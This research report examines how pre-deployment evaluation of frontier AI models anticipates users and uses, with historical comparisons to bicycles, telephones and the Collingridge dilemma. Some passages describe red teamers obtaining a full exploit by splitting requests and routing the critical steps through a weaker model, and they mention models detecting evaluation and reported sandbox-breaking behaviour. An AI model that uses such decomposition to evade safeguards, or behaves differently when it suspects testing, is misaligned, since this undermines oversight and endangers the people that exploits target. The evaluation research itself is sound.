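# How well evaluation before release foresees who will use frontier AI, and for what

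## What evaluation before release examines and what it is asked to foresee

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train them on vast amounts of text and other data, and people use them through chat services, programming tools and products that other companies build on them. The same model can serve a tax lawyer and a schoolchild. Before releasing a new model, a developer has its staff and some outside specialists test it and review the results. This is called pre-deployment evaluation, and most of it concerns what the model can do and how it responds. Whether the model helps or harms anyone also depends on who uses it and for what, but the public has not yet used the model when it is tested.

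In technology assessment, a much older practice, practitioners study the likely social, economic and legal consequences of a technology so that legislators and others can make decisions about it. Both practices rely on assumptions about future users, and this report is about how accurate those assumptions are.

### The steps before a release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its Claude model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, shows how evaluation before release usually proceeds. A developer publishes a system card with a model to report the model's tests, risks and safeguards. This one was published on September 1, 2026, and is more than 200 pages long.

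Testing begins during training, when Anthropic evaluates snapshots of the model taken at several points. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards that lead the finished model to refuse harmful requests, because testers learn little from a model that declines every question about viruses about what it could tell someone who got past the refusals. Much of the work then consists of capability tests, in which testers give the model tasks and score the results.

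In red teaming, testers try to make the model behave harmfully. The contractor Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours red teaming Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests. Each task required reproducing an attack on a publicly known software flaw. The testers never got a complete working attack from Fable alone, but in four sessions they got one by asking Fable for harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps.

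According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests cannot rule out that a model has a given harmful capability, and the model may behave worse than anything testers find.

Anthropic runs most of its evaluations in-house, but outside organisations also contribute findings that inform the launch decision. METR, a group of AI safety researchers, tested how far Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. Version 5.2 followed in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists METR, the UK AI Security Institute and the firm Frontier Design among those who tested it before release.

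Staff then compare the results with the risk thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It is not always clear how they reach a decision from the results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, and he wanted to know what biology score would have crossed the threshold. He still thought most of the decisions were good, but he disputed the one on automated research.

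Evaluation before release often ends in a decision about who gets which version. Fable goes to everyone, with automatic filters that block much work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is the same model with looser filters, and only vetted individuals and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI likewise planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to a group of testers first. Such decisions imply a forecast that some members of the public will have bad intentions and that vetting will keep most of them away from the less restricted version.

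### Tests of the model alone and tests with people

Many of the tests in the September card involve no user. In one, Anthropic gave the model known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and told it to turn them into working attacks, which it did in 245 of 250 attempts. Other tests consist of a single written request and a scored reply. Across 16 policy areas and seven languages, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67 percent of harmful requests when it ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation. On Claude.ai, the consumer service, which adds a system prompt, the figure was 99.53 percent. The product around a model therefore changes its behaviour, and a result from Claude.ai may not hold for people who use the same model in another company's software.

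For longer tests, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. In such conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout in 60 percent of cases without the system prompt and in 94 percent on Claude.ai, with margins of error of 14 and 7 points. The single messages used to test this subject are also invented. Describing its tests of earlier models, Anthropic said that it writes some messages as if from a person in crisis, some as harmless questions, and some, such as requests for fiction, with unclear intent.

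These tests measure how the model responds to an imagined user. They do not show how many real users resemble that person or what those users do after the conversation ends. Anthropic classed its test of online influence campaigns as inconclusive partly because the targets were simulated. A newer problem is that models increasingly recognise artificial settings. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

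Human participants are used mainly in the tests on biological and chemical weapons. Experts worked with a version of Mythos 5.1 and rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning its advice saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated it 0. In a separate 16-hour exercise, five biologists with doctorates worked with specialists in language models to protect a crop against a fictional engineered disease. Seven of nine participants rated the task impossible without the model.

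In these sessions, the model made mistakes of scale and presented guesses as figures. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. Testing the model alone would have revealed the errors, but not that their consequences depended on who was using it.

Work of this kind is still the exception, and it leans towards the malicious user. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) found that evaluations with human subjects or longer conversations were mostly red teaming and left everyday use aside. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), still describe frontier evaluation as a matter of fixed benchmarks, outside annotators and red teaming. They want developers to measure how much harm a person can do with a model beyond what conventional tools already allow. *The Watchtower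 Imperative* (2026) objects that developers evaluate their systems against an unstated model of a typical adult, which leaves out the young and the old. All three works argue for more testing of a particular kind, so they are likely to stress the gap. But Anthropic's weapons tests fit the description fairly well, since the participants were largely scientists and the thresholds concerned catastrophe.

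### Technology assessment

Technology assessment developed in the United States in the 1960s, in debates over issues such as supersonic passenger aircraft and pollution. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to give its members their own source of analysis, and it funded the office until 1995. By then several European parliaments had comparable bodies. France, Britain and Germany have parliamentary offices for technology assessment, and the Rathenau Institute does similar work in the Netherlands. Some practitioners rely on expert reports, while others involve citizens or try to influence designers directly.

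An assessment of a supersonic aircraft differs greatly in scope from a system card. The assessor has to count people who are affected by the aircraft but never fly on it, such as those who live under the flight path and hear the boom. The assessor also has to decide whose losses matter and how to compare them with other people's gains, which is partly a political judgement.

Technology assessment is not part of the release process. A parliamentary office advises a legislature, and no developer has to wait for its report. The pace of releases is also a problem. Anthropic released version 5.1 of its model in September 2026 and version 5.2 in November, so even a three-month study of the first would have come out after the second.

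### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, tried to bring the wider questions into evaluation itself. They drew on safety engineering, where engineers once checked the parts of a plant one by one and treated the combined checks as proof of safety. That approach fails where people and software interact freely, so the paper proposed three layers of evaluation, each of which adds context.

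The capability layer covers the technical system: its training data, its outputs and its performance on tasks. At the human interaction layer, evaluators study people using the system and ask whom it works for and how it affects them. The systemic impact layer covers institutions, the economy and the natural environment. False information matters at all three layers. An evaluator can check a model's answers for errors without involving users. Finding out whether people believe the errors requires experiments with people, and the effect on public trust in the news depends on factors such as whether there are fact-checkers.

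The authors gave developers the main responsibility for capability tests. They thought that companies that build applications were best placed to study interaction, and that governments and other third parties were often best placed to study systemic effects. Work on all three layers can start before release, when an evaluator can already run psychological experiments, pilot a system on a small scale or look at the economic effects of comparable technologies.

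Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged that evaluation before release is weak for general-purpose systems because such systems have no defined users. They suggested inventing plausible applications, starting with the riskiest, and testing the system in those. Because this helps only with applications someone thinks of, they insisted that monitoring of real use must follow.

Researchers still use this 2023 framework, more to sort evaluations than as a procedure. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) restates the layers for research on how models learn from human judgements. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) builds on them to measure how well a society could withstand harm from AI, and finds a similar outlook in documents from Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Evaluation practice was slow to follow. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and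 colleagues, 2025) cites a count from December 2023 in which fewer than 6 percent of evaluations took account of interaction between people and AI.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) has since covered effects such as emotional dependence and loss of autonomy, using 48,540 conversations across ten models. It addresses the human interaction layer, but because the conversations are simulated, its evidence still comes from the behaviour of models. Anthropic's September card is organised differently, into seven areas such as cybersecurity, agentic safety and model welfare.

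### The group, the use and the consequence

The layers sort evaluations by what they examine. To judge foresight, one also has to ask what exactly somebody foresaw. Suppose a company builds a homework tutor for pupils aged 13 to 17. Some lonely teenagers begin talking to it late at night about their families and their fears. Because they all see the tutor as company, they are what sociologists call a relevant social group. Over the following year, some of them stop taking their troubles to adults.

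A capability test would show whether the tutor gets algebra right and how it answers a message about self-harm. The company would see the late-night conversations before launch only if it let teenagers use the tutor at home for several weeks. Only an evaluation at the systemic layer, across many schools, would detect a change in how many pupils visit school counsellors.

The company has three things to foresee here: the group (lonely teenagers), the use (confiding) and the consequence (silence towards adults). It can easily foresee one and miss another. It knows that teenagers will use its tutor, but it may expect them to use it only for homework. Or it may expect them to confide in the tutor and assume that this can only help them.

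Foresight also comes in degrees. A developer has *named* something if it mentioned it before release, *estimated* it if it forecast how often it would occur, and *acted on* it if it changed the release because of it. With made-up figures, the tutor's case looks like this:

| | Named | Estimated | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group: lonely teenagers | A planning memo mentions them | "One pupil in twenty" | First release only in supervised classrooms |
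| Use: confiding | The system card mentions personal conversations | "One conversation in fifty" | The tutor suggests a person to talk to |
| Consequence: silence towards adults | A psychologist warns of it | "Two percent fewer visits to counsellors" | Launch waits until schools have a counsellor on call |

Listing possible harms is easy, and a long enough list will contain almost anything that later happens. An estimate such as "one conversation in fifty" is easier to prove wrong, because the company can check it against its records. But a company can act on a problem without first estimating how many people it will affect. Shortly before launch, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping, and it rewrote part of the Claude.ai system prompt in response.

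The same card shows how uneven foresight can be within one release. One of its weapons thresholds specifies a group (people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree), a use (making a known chemical or biological weapon) and a consequence (catastrophic damage). Anthropic acted on all three with filters and access controls. It described the remaining risk as low but not negligible, without giving a number.

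In the pages on disordered eating, Anthropic briefly counts it as progress that Mythos 5.1 less often presents itself as a confidant for sensitive disclosures. This at least implies that people may confide in the model, but the evidence concerns the model's behavior in test conversations. Claude.ai admits only adults, and business customers who serve minors must add their own safeguards. The age rule restricts teenagers' access, but it would take a separate forecast to estimate how many teenagers will use the service anyway and how many of them will be looking for company.

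## How social groups shape a technology

Sociologists have argued since the 1980s that "relevant social groups", whose members share a view of what a technology is for, shape how it turns out. Lonely teenagers who see an AI homework tutor as company would be one such group. This work gives some reason to doubt that anyone can foresee a technology's users before it has any.

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) set out the approach that scholars now call the social construction of technology. They argued against histories in which each invention leads naturally to a better one. A history of this kind traces the bicycle from the high-wheeled "Ordinary", later nicknamed the penny-farthing, to the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle, and treats the other designs of the 1880s as amusing mistakes. Pinch and Bijker objected that people at the time took those designs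 seriously as rivals. Manufacturers produced some of them commercially, whereas Lawson's Bicyclette, which in hindsight looks like the ancestor of the modern bicycle, failed commercially.

### The bicycle and its groups

Pinch and Bijker define a relevant social group as people or organisations who attach the same meanings to an artefact. Members may never have met, and they need not use the artefact. The analyst asks what problems each group has with it, since on this account a feature becomes a problem only when some group minds it.

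Social groups have different concerns, so the same artefact can mean different things to each of them, a property called interpretive flexibility. Pinch and Bijker applied the idea to design as well as opinion. If groups want different things, there is no one best way to build the artefact. Closure comes when the groups stop disputing and the design settles. For the safety bicycle this took nineteen years, from 1879 to 1898. After that, nobody had to specify that a bicycle had low wheels, a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

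The Ordinary's riders were "young men of means and nerve", among them clerks and schoolmasters, and they rode mainly for sport. Bijker wrote in *Do not despair* (1990) that one could call the Ordinary a dangerous machine that did not work, but that for these riders it was a macho machine that worked well.

Convention kept women off the Ordinary, though they could ride tricycles. In 1885 a magazine's advice column told a young lady that riding a bicycle was not sinful in itself and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Pinch and Bijker point out that such a conflict can be resolved technically, for example by building a lower machine, or morally, for example if the public gets used to women in trousers. Makers expected women to become important customers, and a reviewer at the 1890 Stanley Exhibition, an annual cycle show, noticed how many safety bicycles they had adapted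 for ladies. The makers had therefore identified women as future users and designed for them, though Pinch and Bijker mention no estimate of how many would ride.

Other people rejected bicycles. A clergyman who toured on one described people throwing stones at him and pushing sticks into his wheels, especially in villages just after school closed. Pinch and Bijker count these "anti-cyclists" as a relevant social group because the bicycle clearly meant something to them.

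The air tyre is their main example of closure. John Dunlop and its other supporters offered it as a cure for vibration, which was worse on small wheels. Sporting cyclists, who rode high wheels, did not see vibration as a problem. Most engineers thought the tyre a monstrosity, and the public found it funny. One exhibition reviewer, who admitted he had not tried it, predicted that its looks alone would keep it out of general use.

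Then someone fitted air tyres to a racing bicycle. The crowd at the track laughed until it outpaced all its rivals, and before long no serious racer would compete on anything else. Pinch and Bijker call this closure by redefinition, because the sporting cyclists and the public accepted the tyre as the answer to a different problem, how to go as fast as possible. The tyre's supporters had also been right about comfort. According to the Science Museum's *good vibrations*, air tyres cut vibration dramatically, and makers gradually dropped the competing sprung frames. But the supporters had not foreseen that speed would win over the racers.

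### An argument that evaluation must miss groups

Pinch and Bijker were not writing about evaluation before release, but their concepts suggest an argument against it:

1. A shared meaning defines a relevant social group.
2. People form the meaning of a technology by using it.
3. Evaluation takes place before people use the technology.
4. Therefore, evaluation cannot list the relevant social groups.

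The definition of a group is a stipulation, so it should be judged by its usefulness. It does make the evaluator's job harder, because a company can easily list "pupils aged 13 to 17", but those pupils may see the tutor in quite different ways. Still, Pinch and Bijker themselves began with ordinary categories. They took cyclists as a provisional group, asked whether its members agreed on what a bicycle was, and split off women because doing so explained more. They doubted that women would be worth treating separately in a history of fluorescent lamps. An evaluator could proceed in the same way, with some judgement about which categories are likely to matter for the product.

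The claim that meanings form in use is more disputable, though it has respectable support. *From Access to Realized Affordances* (2026), on university students and generative AI, adopts the organisation scholar Wanda Orlikowski's view that technology acquires meaning as people use it in particular circumstances. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, cite research on rural America, where men adapted their cars to serve as mobile sources of power. It seems more likely that they discovered this use after they owned a car than that they bought one for it. Many of the teenagers who confide in the tutor probably also discovered that use after they had started using it.

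But the anti-cyclists formed their view by watching other people ride, not by riding themselves. The exhibition reviewer judged air tyres by their look and by other people's reports, without having ridden on them. Watching races changed the public's mind about the tyres too. People evidently decide what a technology means to them from what they see and hear, and opponents may do so very early. A teachers' union could object to the homework tutor after reading only a press release, and the company could learn of the objection before launch by asking the union.

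Users of an earlier version are a further exception. Racing cyclists knew what they wanted from a bicycle long before the air tyre existed, so people could see that a faster tyre would interest them without having to discover a new meaning for it. They did not know that the air tyre was faster until it was raced on the track. At least one racer may have realised this earlier. *Extraordinary Cycling*, an article in New Zealand's *Otago Witness* of December 1890, mentions that R. J. Mecredy, who held the record for the mile on air tyres, had foreshadowed the new speeds in a letter to a magazine long before.

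On this reading, the air tyre is largely a case of a missing test. Pinch and Bijker might reply that somebody first has to decide that a race is the right test, and they note that a track may not match everyday roads. But the sporting cyclists had already decided for themselves that it was the right test.

Most frontier models follow an earlier version. When Anthropic released version 5.2 of its model, it could reasonably assume that many people would use it as they had used version 5.1. Past use is a poorer guide to what people will do if they have not yet taken up the technology or will want something new from it.

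*The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (Rosen, 1993) describes a small group in Marin County, California, who began racing down Mount Tamalpais on old Schwinn Excelsiors in the early 1970s. These were children's bicycles, popular with newspaper boys, and their frames happened to be sturdy enough for a mountainside. The safety bicycle's design had been settled since the 1890s, but decades of experience with it had not led the industry to expect these riders. Schwinn noticed them because they ordered so many spare parts. It then built a model for them, the Clunker Five, which failed, and this suggests that a company can detect a new group and still misjudge what its members want.

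Some people use a model before its release. The developer's own staff do, and so did the biologists who tried to protect a crop with Anthropic's model. A few people working on a set task may reveal a meaning that nobody had thought of, but they cannot reveal how common that meaning will become.

The argument also has a logical gap. Its premises would show at most that evaluators cannot observe the groups in advance. The conclusion that evaluators cannot list them depends on a further assumption, that nobody can guess a meaning before anyone holds it, and the bicycle makers' expectations about women count against that assumption.

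Before release, an evaluator can list opponents, existing users and other groups whose wishes are already known. But the list does not show how many people will belong to each group, and nobody can establish that it is complete. Nobody can be sure of that even after release, since the mountain bikers appeared some eighty years after the bicycle's design had settled. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that evaluators should keep looking for groups after release, and it gives no reason to stop listing them beforehand.

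### People and interests that the account leaves out

The political theorist Langdon Winner criticised the whole approach in 1993. According to AcaWiki's summary of his article, *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, he complained that sociologists who study the "relevant" actors discount the "irrelevant" ones, whom the technology also affects. He thought they also neglected the technology's consequences and set moral questions aside, which amounted to accepting things as they are.

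His complaint about people being left out follows from the definition of a relevant social group. Suppose an employer uses a chatbot to reject job applications without telling the applicants. A rejected applicant attaches no meaning to a system she has never heard of, so she belongs to no relevant social group, even though the system may be the reason she didn't get the job. An evaluator who looked only for shared meanings would miss her.

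Bijker had already answered a similar charge from Stewart Russell, who feared that sociologists who explain successful and failed technologies in the same terms would end up politically neutral. Bijker compared himself to Voltaire, who supposedly replied to such an accusation that some things were still forbidden without God, but for other reasons. Sociologists could likewise still take sides. *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* adds, in reply to Winner, that Bijker and others were increasingly turning to practical problems. These are fair answers to the charge of indifference, but they do not provide a method for finding the rejected applicant.

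Klein and Kleinman's main complaint is that Pinch and Bijker neglect power, implicitly treating the groups as equals who all help shape the design when some may be unable to take part. The usual research method makes this worse. Bijker recommends that a researcher "roll a snowball" by interviewing a few participants, asking them which other groups matter, interviewing those groups, and so on. If the participants have excluded a group, they may not mention it, and the researcher will not learn why it is missing. Klein and Kleinman note that Bijker's 1995 account of the bicycle gave manufacturers a larger part than the 1984 version did, and also gave attention to Parliament and advertising. A developer who asks its current customers who else might use a model could likewise miss groups that those customers don't mention.

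Evidence from cycling supports them. *Extraordinary Cycling* attributes the early hostility to the air tyre mainly to makers with huge stocks of ordinary tyres, and alleges that some of them employed cycling papers to attack it. The writer was enthusiastic about the new tyre and may have been unfair to its opponents, but the commercial motive is plausible and has little to do with what the tyre meant to riders.

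Many race promoters also barred air tyres as too fast, but the tyres spread anyway. Ahmed and colleagues (2014) describe how a "super actor", the sport's governing body, helped end the recumbent bicycle's chances of spreading by banning it from races in the 1930s. The rider of a recumbent pedals leaning back. A forecaster who knew only each group's opinion of the two inventions would have struggled to explain why one ban mattered so much more than the other.

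Rosen objects that Pinch and Bijker treat "women" and "elderly men" as natural units, although together these made up more than half of the adult population, and do not explain how many of them cycled or which social classes they came from. Rosen argues that society constructs such groups just as it constructs bicycles. Mountain bikers, for instance, soon wanted different frames. The Californians liked a long one with slack angles, which was stable at speed downhill, while riders in the logging country of the American Northwest needed a steeper one for more control in getting over small logs. Pinch and Bijker do advise splitting a group whose members disagree, but a forecaster who writes down "students" or "programmers" has to guess where the group will divide, which a historian can see afterwards.

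Bijker answered this kind of criticism with another concept, the technological frame. It covers the goals, theories, rules of thumb, testing procedures and model examples that members of a group share when they deal with a technology. A frame makes some ideas easy to have and others hard, which explains why people are not free to interpret an artefact in any way they like.

The concept also applies to evaluators. A red team with a set of known attacks and an agreed way to score them will think of another attacker more readily than of a lonely pupil.

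Klein and Kleinman call the technological frame an important first step but find Bijker vague about where power comes from. Prell (2009), in *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'*, applied the concept to Connected Kids, an information system about youth services in Troy, New York. A city official had asked two professors for help after the city's Youth Bureau closed, and they raised the money, including $900,000 from the National Science Foundation. Prell interviewed 37 people involved in the project and concluded that access to resources had largely set its direction and put the professors in charge. The frame includes so many kinds of influence, from values to tools, that it tended to hide the influence of resources.

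### From explaining the past to forecasting

Prell's study shows that a method scholars built for history can also be applied to a project in progress. She began her research in 2000, while the project she studied was still taking shape. But the method may help less with forecasts, because her interviewees were already involved in the project. They could explain what the system meant to them and to its funders, but they could say much less about the families who would later use it or ignore it.

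Forecasting which group's meaning will prevail is harder still. Bijker holds that a machine's working results from its acceptance by relevant groups and cannot cause that acceptance. If so, a forecaster cannot argue that people will adopt a design because it works. Something else must explain adoption, but Klein and Kleinman complain that Bijker repeatedly reports a success without saying what caused it. If his approach does not explain why one group prevailed in past cases, forecasters cannot expect it to predict which group will prevail in a new one.

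In *Science, relativism and the new sociology of technology*, their reply to Russell, Pinch and Bijker describe the field's aim as explaining how society shapes technology. They never promised forecasts, and in 1984 they called their model primarily heuristic, a way to bring out what is relevant.

Naming social groups can help an evaluator as a heuristic. Before the first race on air tyres, somebody could have asked which other cyclists had a problem that the tyre might solve. Racers who wanted more speed seem an obvious answer now that the outcome is known, but the same question would also have produced groups that never took up the tyre, and the method could not have distinguished them from the racers. The question would have been most useful early on, because in Bijker's view closure is almost irreversible, and afterwards people can hardly imagine the alternatives. This is close to the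 Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to change while its effects are still unknown.

*The Three Social Dimensions of Chatbot Technology* (Figueroa-Torres, 2024) uses the concepts of relevant social groups and interpretive flexibility to describe what chatbots are to different people. Computer scientists see them as experiments to improve, businesses as a way to automate dealings with customers, and some users as a source of intimacy.

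These meanings overlap, and the last of them is old. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and people's reactions to it helped make him a critic who warned of dependence on such systems. Anyone preparing to release a chatbot in the 2020s could therefore have identified emotional use as a possible use from this history. Figueroa-Torres does not estimate how common it is, and Rosen's objection applies to his broad categories, since intimacy covers both a teenager avoiding her parents and a widower who misses conversation.

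Grill (2024), in *Constructing Capabilities*, applies related ideas to the testing of generative AI, including tests that involve no users. In December 2023, for example, Google reported that its Gemini Ultra model had scored 90 percent on a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. Grill argues that such scores are partly constructed, because companies with a stake in the result choose which tests to publish. He also regards a capability as something that people and a model accomplish together in a particular situation. One user got ChatGPT to identify an illness that doctors had been unable to diagnose, but someone with different symptoms and a different prompt might get worthless advice. Users also share tricks, such as promising the chatbot a tip, so people may be able to do more with a model after its release even if the model stays the same.

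Grill worked from public materials and the scholarly literature and did not measure how much any of this matters. Models have improved a lot since 2024, and some of the tricks may no longer make a difference. But users' ingenuity still matters. The red teamers who tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1, for example, got a complete attack only by bringing in a weaker model. A developer that already suspects what users will attempt can hire testers with that kind of ingenuity, but it is harder to hire testers for a use that nobody has thought of.

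## Whether social effects can be foreseen early

Missing a use before release would matter less if developers could easily correct the technology once the use appeared. David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that such corrections are usually difficult. Writers on technology assessment still treat his argument, known as the Collingridge dilemma, as a basic reference.

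Collingridge argued that technology is hard to control for two reasons. Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its harmful social effects well enough to justify controlling it. Once the effects are plain, the technology has become so established that changing it is slow and expensive.

Both premises of the dilemma are matters of degree. There may be a middle period in which the effects have begun to show and the technology is still fairly easy to change. The dilemma is worse the shorter that period is. Its severity also depends on how much knowledge is enough to act on. A parliament would want strong evidence before banning an AI homework tutor, but the tutor's maker needs much less to add a line suggesting that an unhappy pupil talk to an adult.

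*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review, restates the dilemma as a tension between the social conditions that support knowledge and those that support control. On this account, control requires technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. A technology could therefore be easy to alter but remain uncontrolled because nobody has the authority or political support to alter it.

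### Collingridge's remedy

Scholars often cite the dilemma without engaging much with the rest of Collingridge's work, as Genus and Stirling (2018) complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to advise decision makers to prefer decisions they could correct. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he treated error as unavoidable, and so rejected the idea that a rational decision is one that its makers can fully justify in advance.

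He defined the "control cost" of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken. When nobody knows this cost in advance, he favoured options with low fixed costs, since less money is lost if they fail. He also wanted technologies to be insensitive to error, meaning that people can find and fix a mistake quickly and that the mistake makes little difference to the final result. And he wanted societies to keep several technologies available to avoid relying on one.

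Electricity was one of Collingridge's examples. A country that builds many small generators can stop building if demand is lower than expected, whereas a country that builds one huge power station has already spent the money. He accepted that power from the small generators might be more expensive. His signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied them to nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

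Collingridge did not trust experts to notice their own mistakes. He thought they tended to be too optimistic and to serve the large organisations that commissioned their work. Genus and Stirling give the example of Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge therefore wanted public debate and monitoring to continue long after a technology came into use.

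Following this advice, someone evaluating an AI model before release would ask not only who will use it, but also how soon the developer would notice if its expectations were wrong, and how difficult or expensive it would be to put things right. The developer can largely answer the last two questions without predicting any particular group of users.

Genus and Stirling are sympathetic to Collingridge, who wanted disparate interest groups to share power, each with a veto. But they find that he never explained how to identify in advance who will be affected or how to give those people real influence. This is a serious omission, because the harm from a mistake depends on whose losses one counts. If the tutor's maker corrects a fault after six months, doing so may cost the company almost nothing, but a pupil will have spent half a school year with the faulty version.

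Climate change poses another problem for Collingridge, who preferred small steps, because it seems to require fast and sweeping change. Genus and Stirling reply that small steps can add up to a transformation, though they admit the tension remains. Other critics accused Collingridge of treating technology and society as separate things. He answered in 1985 that the story of technology obviously includes its social and institutional side.

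Some recent writers think regulation can do what Collingridge asked. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, present the European Union's AI Act as a way to act early and still stay flexible. They point to its "regulatory sandboxes", in which developers try out a system under official supervision before selling it, and the authorities can halt the trial if serious problems arise. But a sandbox mainly tests the uses that a developer brings to it, so it is less likely to reveal uses that customers will later invent.

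### What people foresaw about the telephone

The knowledge premise is a claim about forecasting, so past forecasts can test it. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, collected 186 predictions about the telephone, spanning 65 years, for *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983). *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002) summarised his findings and applied his method to the internet. Pool thought some forecasts were good and others bad, and he had trouble identifying what set the better forecasters apart. But the best forecasts came from people who analysed the market and the technology together.

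An engineer in 1876 who knew only that sound could travel along a wire had no way to choose between a device for conversation and a device for concerts, since both seemed plausible. According to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*, Alexander Graham Bell impressed the judges at that year's exhibition in Philadelphia by reciting Hamlet's soliloquy over the telephone. Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Hungary in 1893. It offered news, stock prices, concerts and lectures, and eventually had more than six thousand subscribers.

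The people who forecast broadcasting by telephone correctly expected the public to want news and entertainment at home, but radio later took over the business of supplying them.

William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, did consider the market when he said in 1878 that Americans needed the telephone more than the British did, because Britain had plenty of messengers and errand boys. Elon University includes his remark in a collection of early predictions. It may have been accurate in 1878, but it would hold as a forecast only if errand boys stayed cheap and plentiful.

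In the most famous misjudgement, William Orton, president of the Western Union Telegraph Company, refused to buy Bell's patents for $100,000 in 1876. His company had more than seven thousand telegraph offices and carried nearly twenty million messages that year, so he had little reason to think it needed what he supposedly called an "electrical toy". Many histories also quote a scathing report by a Western Union committee, but Elon University warns that some consider the story apocryphal. People collect such anecdotes because they are funny, which makes them a poor guide to how often forecasters fail.

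Pool's record of predicted social effects is more useful. In the late nineteenth century, people said that the telephone would spread democracy, promote world peace, let people move out of cities, reduce loneliness and damage the art of writing. They also said it would help both criminals and the police, so some of the predictions were bound to look accurate later.

Knowledge of the subject may have protected some people from the worst errors. Pool noted that the forecasts that the telephone would defeat crime came from journalists and reformers, not from the telephone's developers or experts in law enforcement. But people who understood the device did not always foresee its effects. John J. Carty, an AT&T chief engineer, wrote in 1891 that wireless telephony was an interesting possibility. He also predicted that a world telephone system would require a common language or understanding of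 languages and join all peoples in one brotherhood.

The case of sociable calls is harder to reconcile with the knowledge premise. In *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité*, a history of American telephone advertising, the sociologist Claude Fischer (1990) recounts that the telephone's promoters assumed people would use it as they had used the telegraph, from which it descended. Companies recommended it for urgent messages and grocery orders, complained about frivolous calls and told customers to be businesslike. Customers chatted anyway, but the companies did not start to promote the telephone as a way of keeping in touch until the 1920s.

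Fischer credits customers alone with this change. The *Book Review* of his later history, *America Calling*, in the journal JITE describes his main theme as consumers' power to decide which uses of a technology predominate. It says he supports this with industry documents, advertisements and quantitative analysis.

The companies had plenty of evidence of social calls, though. They complained about frivolous calls, so they must have known that people made them, and Bell's system grew from nearly 600,000 telephones in 1900 to 5.8 million in 1910. Nineteenth-century predictions had also included a social benefit, reduced loneliness. The industry knew that people used the telephone socially but regarded this as misuse. Collingridge's complaint about dogmatic experts explains this better than his premise about missing knowledge.

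### Forecasts of devices and forecasts of users

Pool's collection does not give a success rate, which requires a fixed list of forecasts made in advance. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published such a list in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, naming a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that fewer than half were judged good and timely, meaning they had occurred by the century's end. Kahn and Wiener were therefore clearly overconfident.

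About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were judged correct, compared with less than about 50 percent in every other field. Albright's explanation is that the power of the underlying technologies was already rising steadily in 1967 and their cost was falling, so forecasters could extend the trend.

This is encouraging for forecasting what AI models will be able to do, because some of their abilities also follow trends. But Kahn and Wiener were listing innovations, and someone can correctly forecast that a machine will exist without knowing who will want it. In the late 1970s, technical experts expected electronic mail to beat the fax machine easily, since it needed far fewer bits to send the same text. Businesses took up fax sooner, probably because electronic mail had incompatible standards and was harder for operators to learn.

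Forecasts about users are also harder to grade. Book and Frontani, working with students at Elon University, gathered 244 predictions about the internet from 1993 to 1995, mainly from publications such as the *New York Times* and *Wired*. They sorted the predictions by whether each concerned a use of the internet, a change in society or both. The predictions dealt somewhat more with uses than Pool's telephone predictions did, though the difference was not significant. Book and Frontani chose not to mark the predictions right or wrong because most were too vague to measure.

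A few forecasts included numbers. Nicholas Negroponte of MIT guessed that a billion people would be online by 2000, while the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf expected 300 million by the end of the decade. At least one of them had to be badly wrong, and neither number shows what those people would be doing online. Book and Frontani note that by 1993 some other forecasters had correctly predicted that people would use the internet to see their bank records and buy airline tickets.

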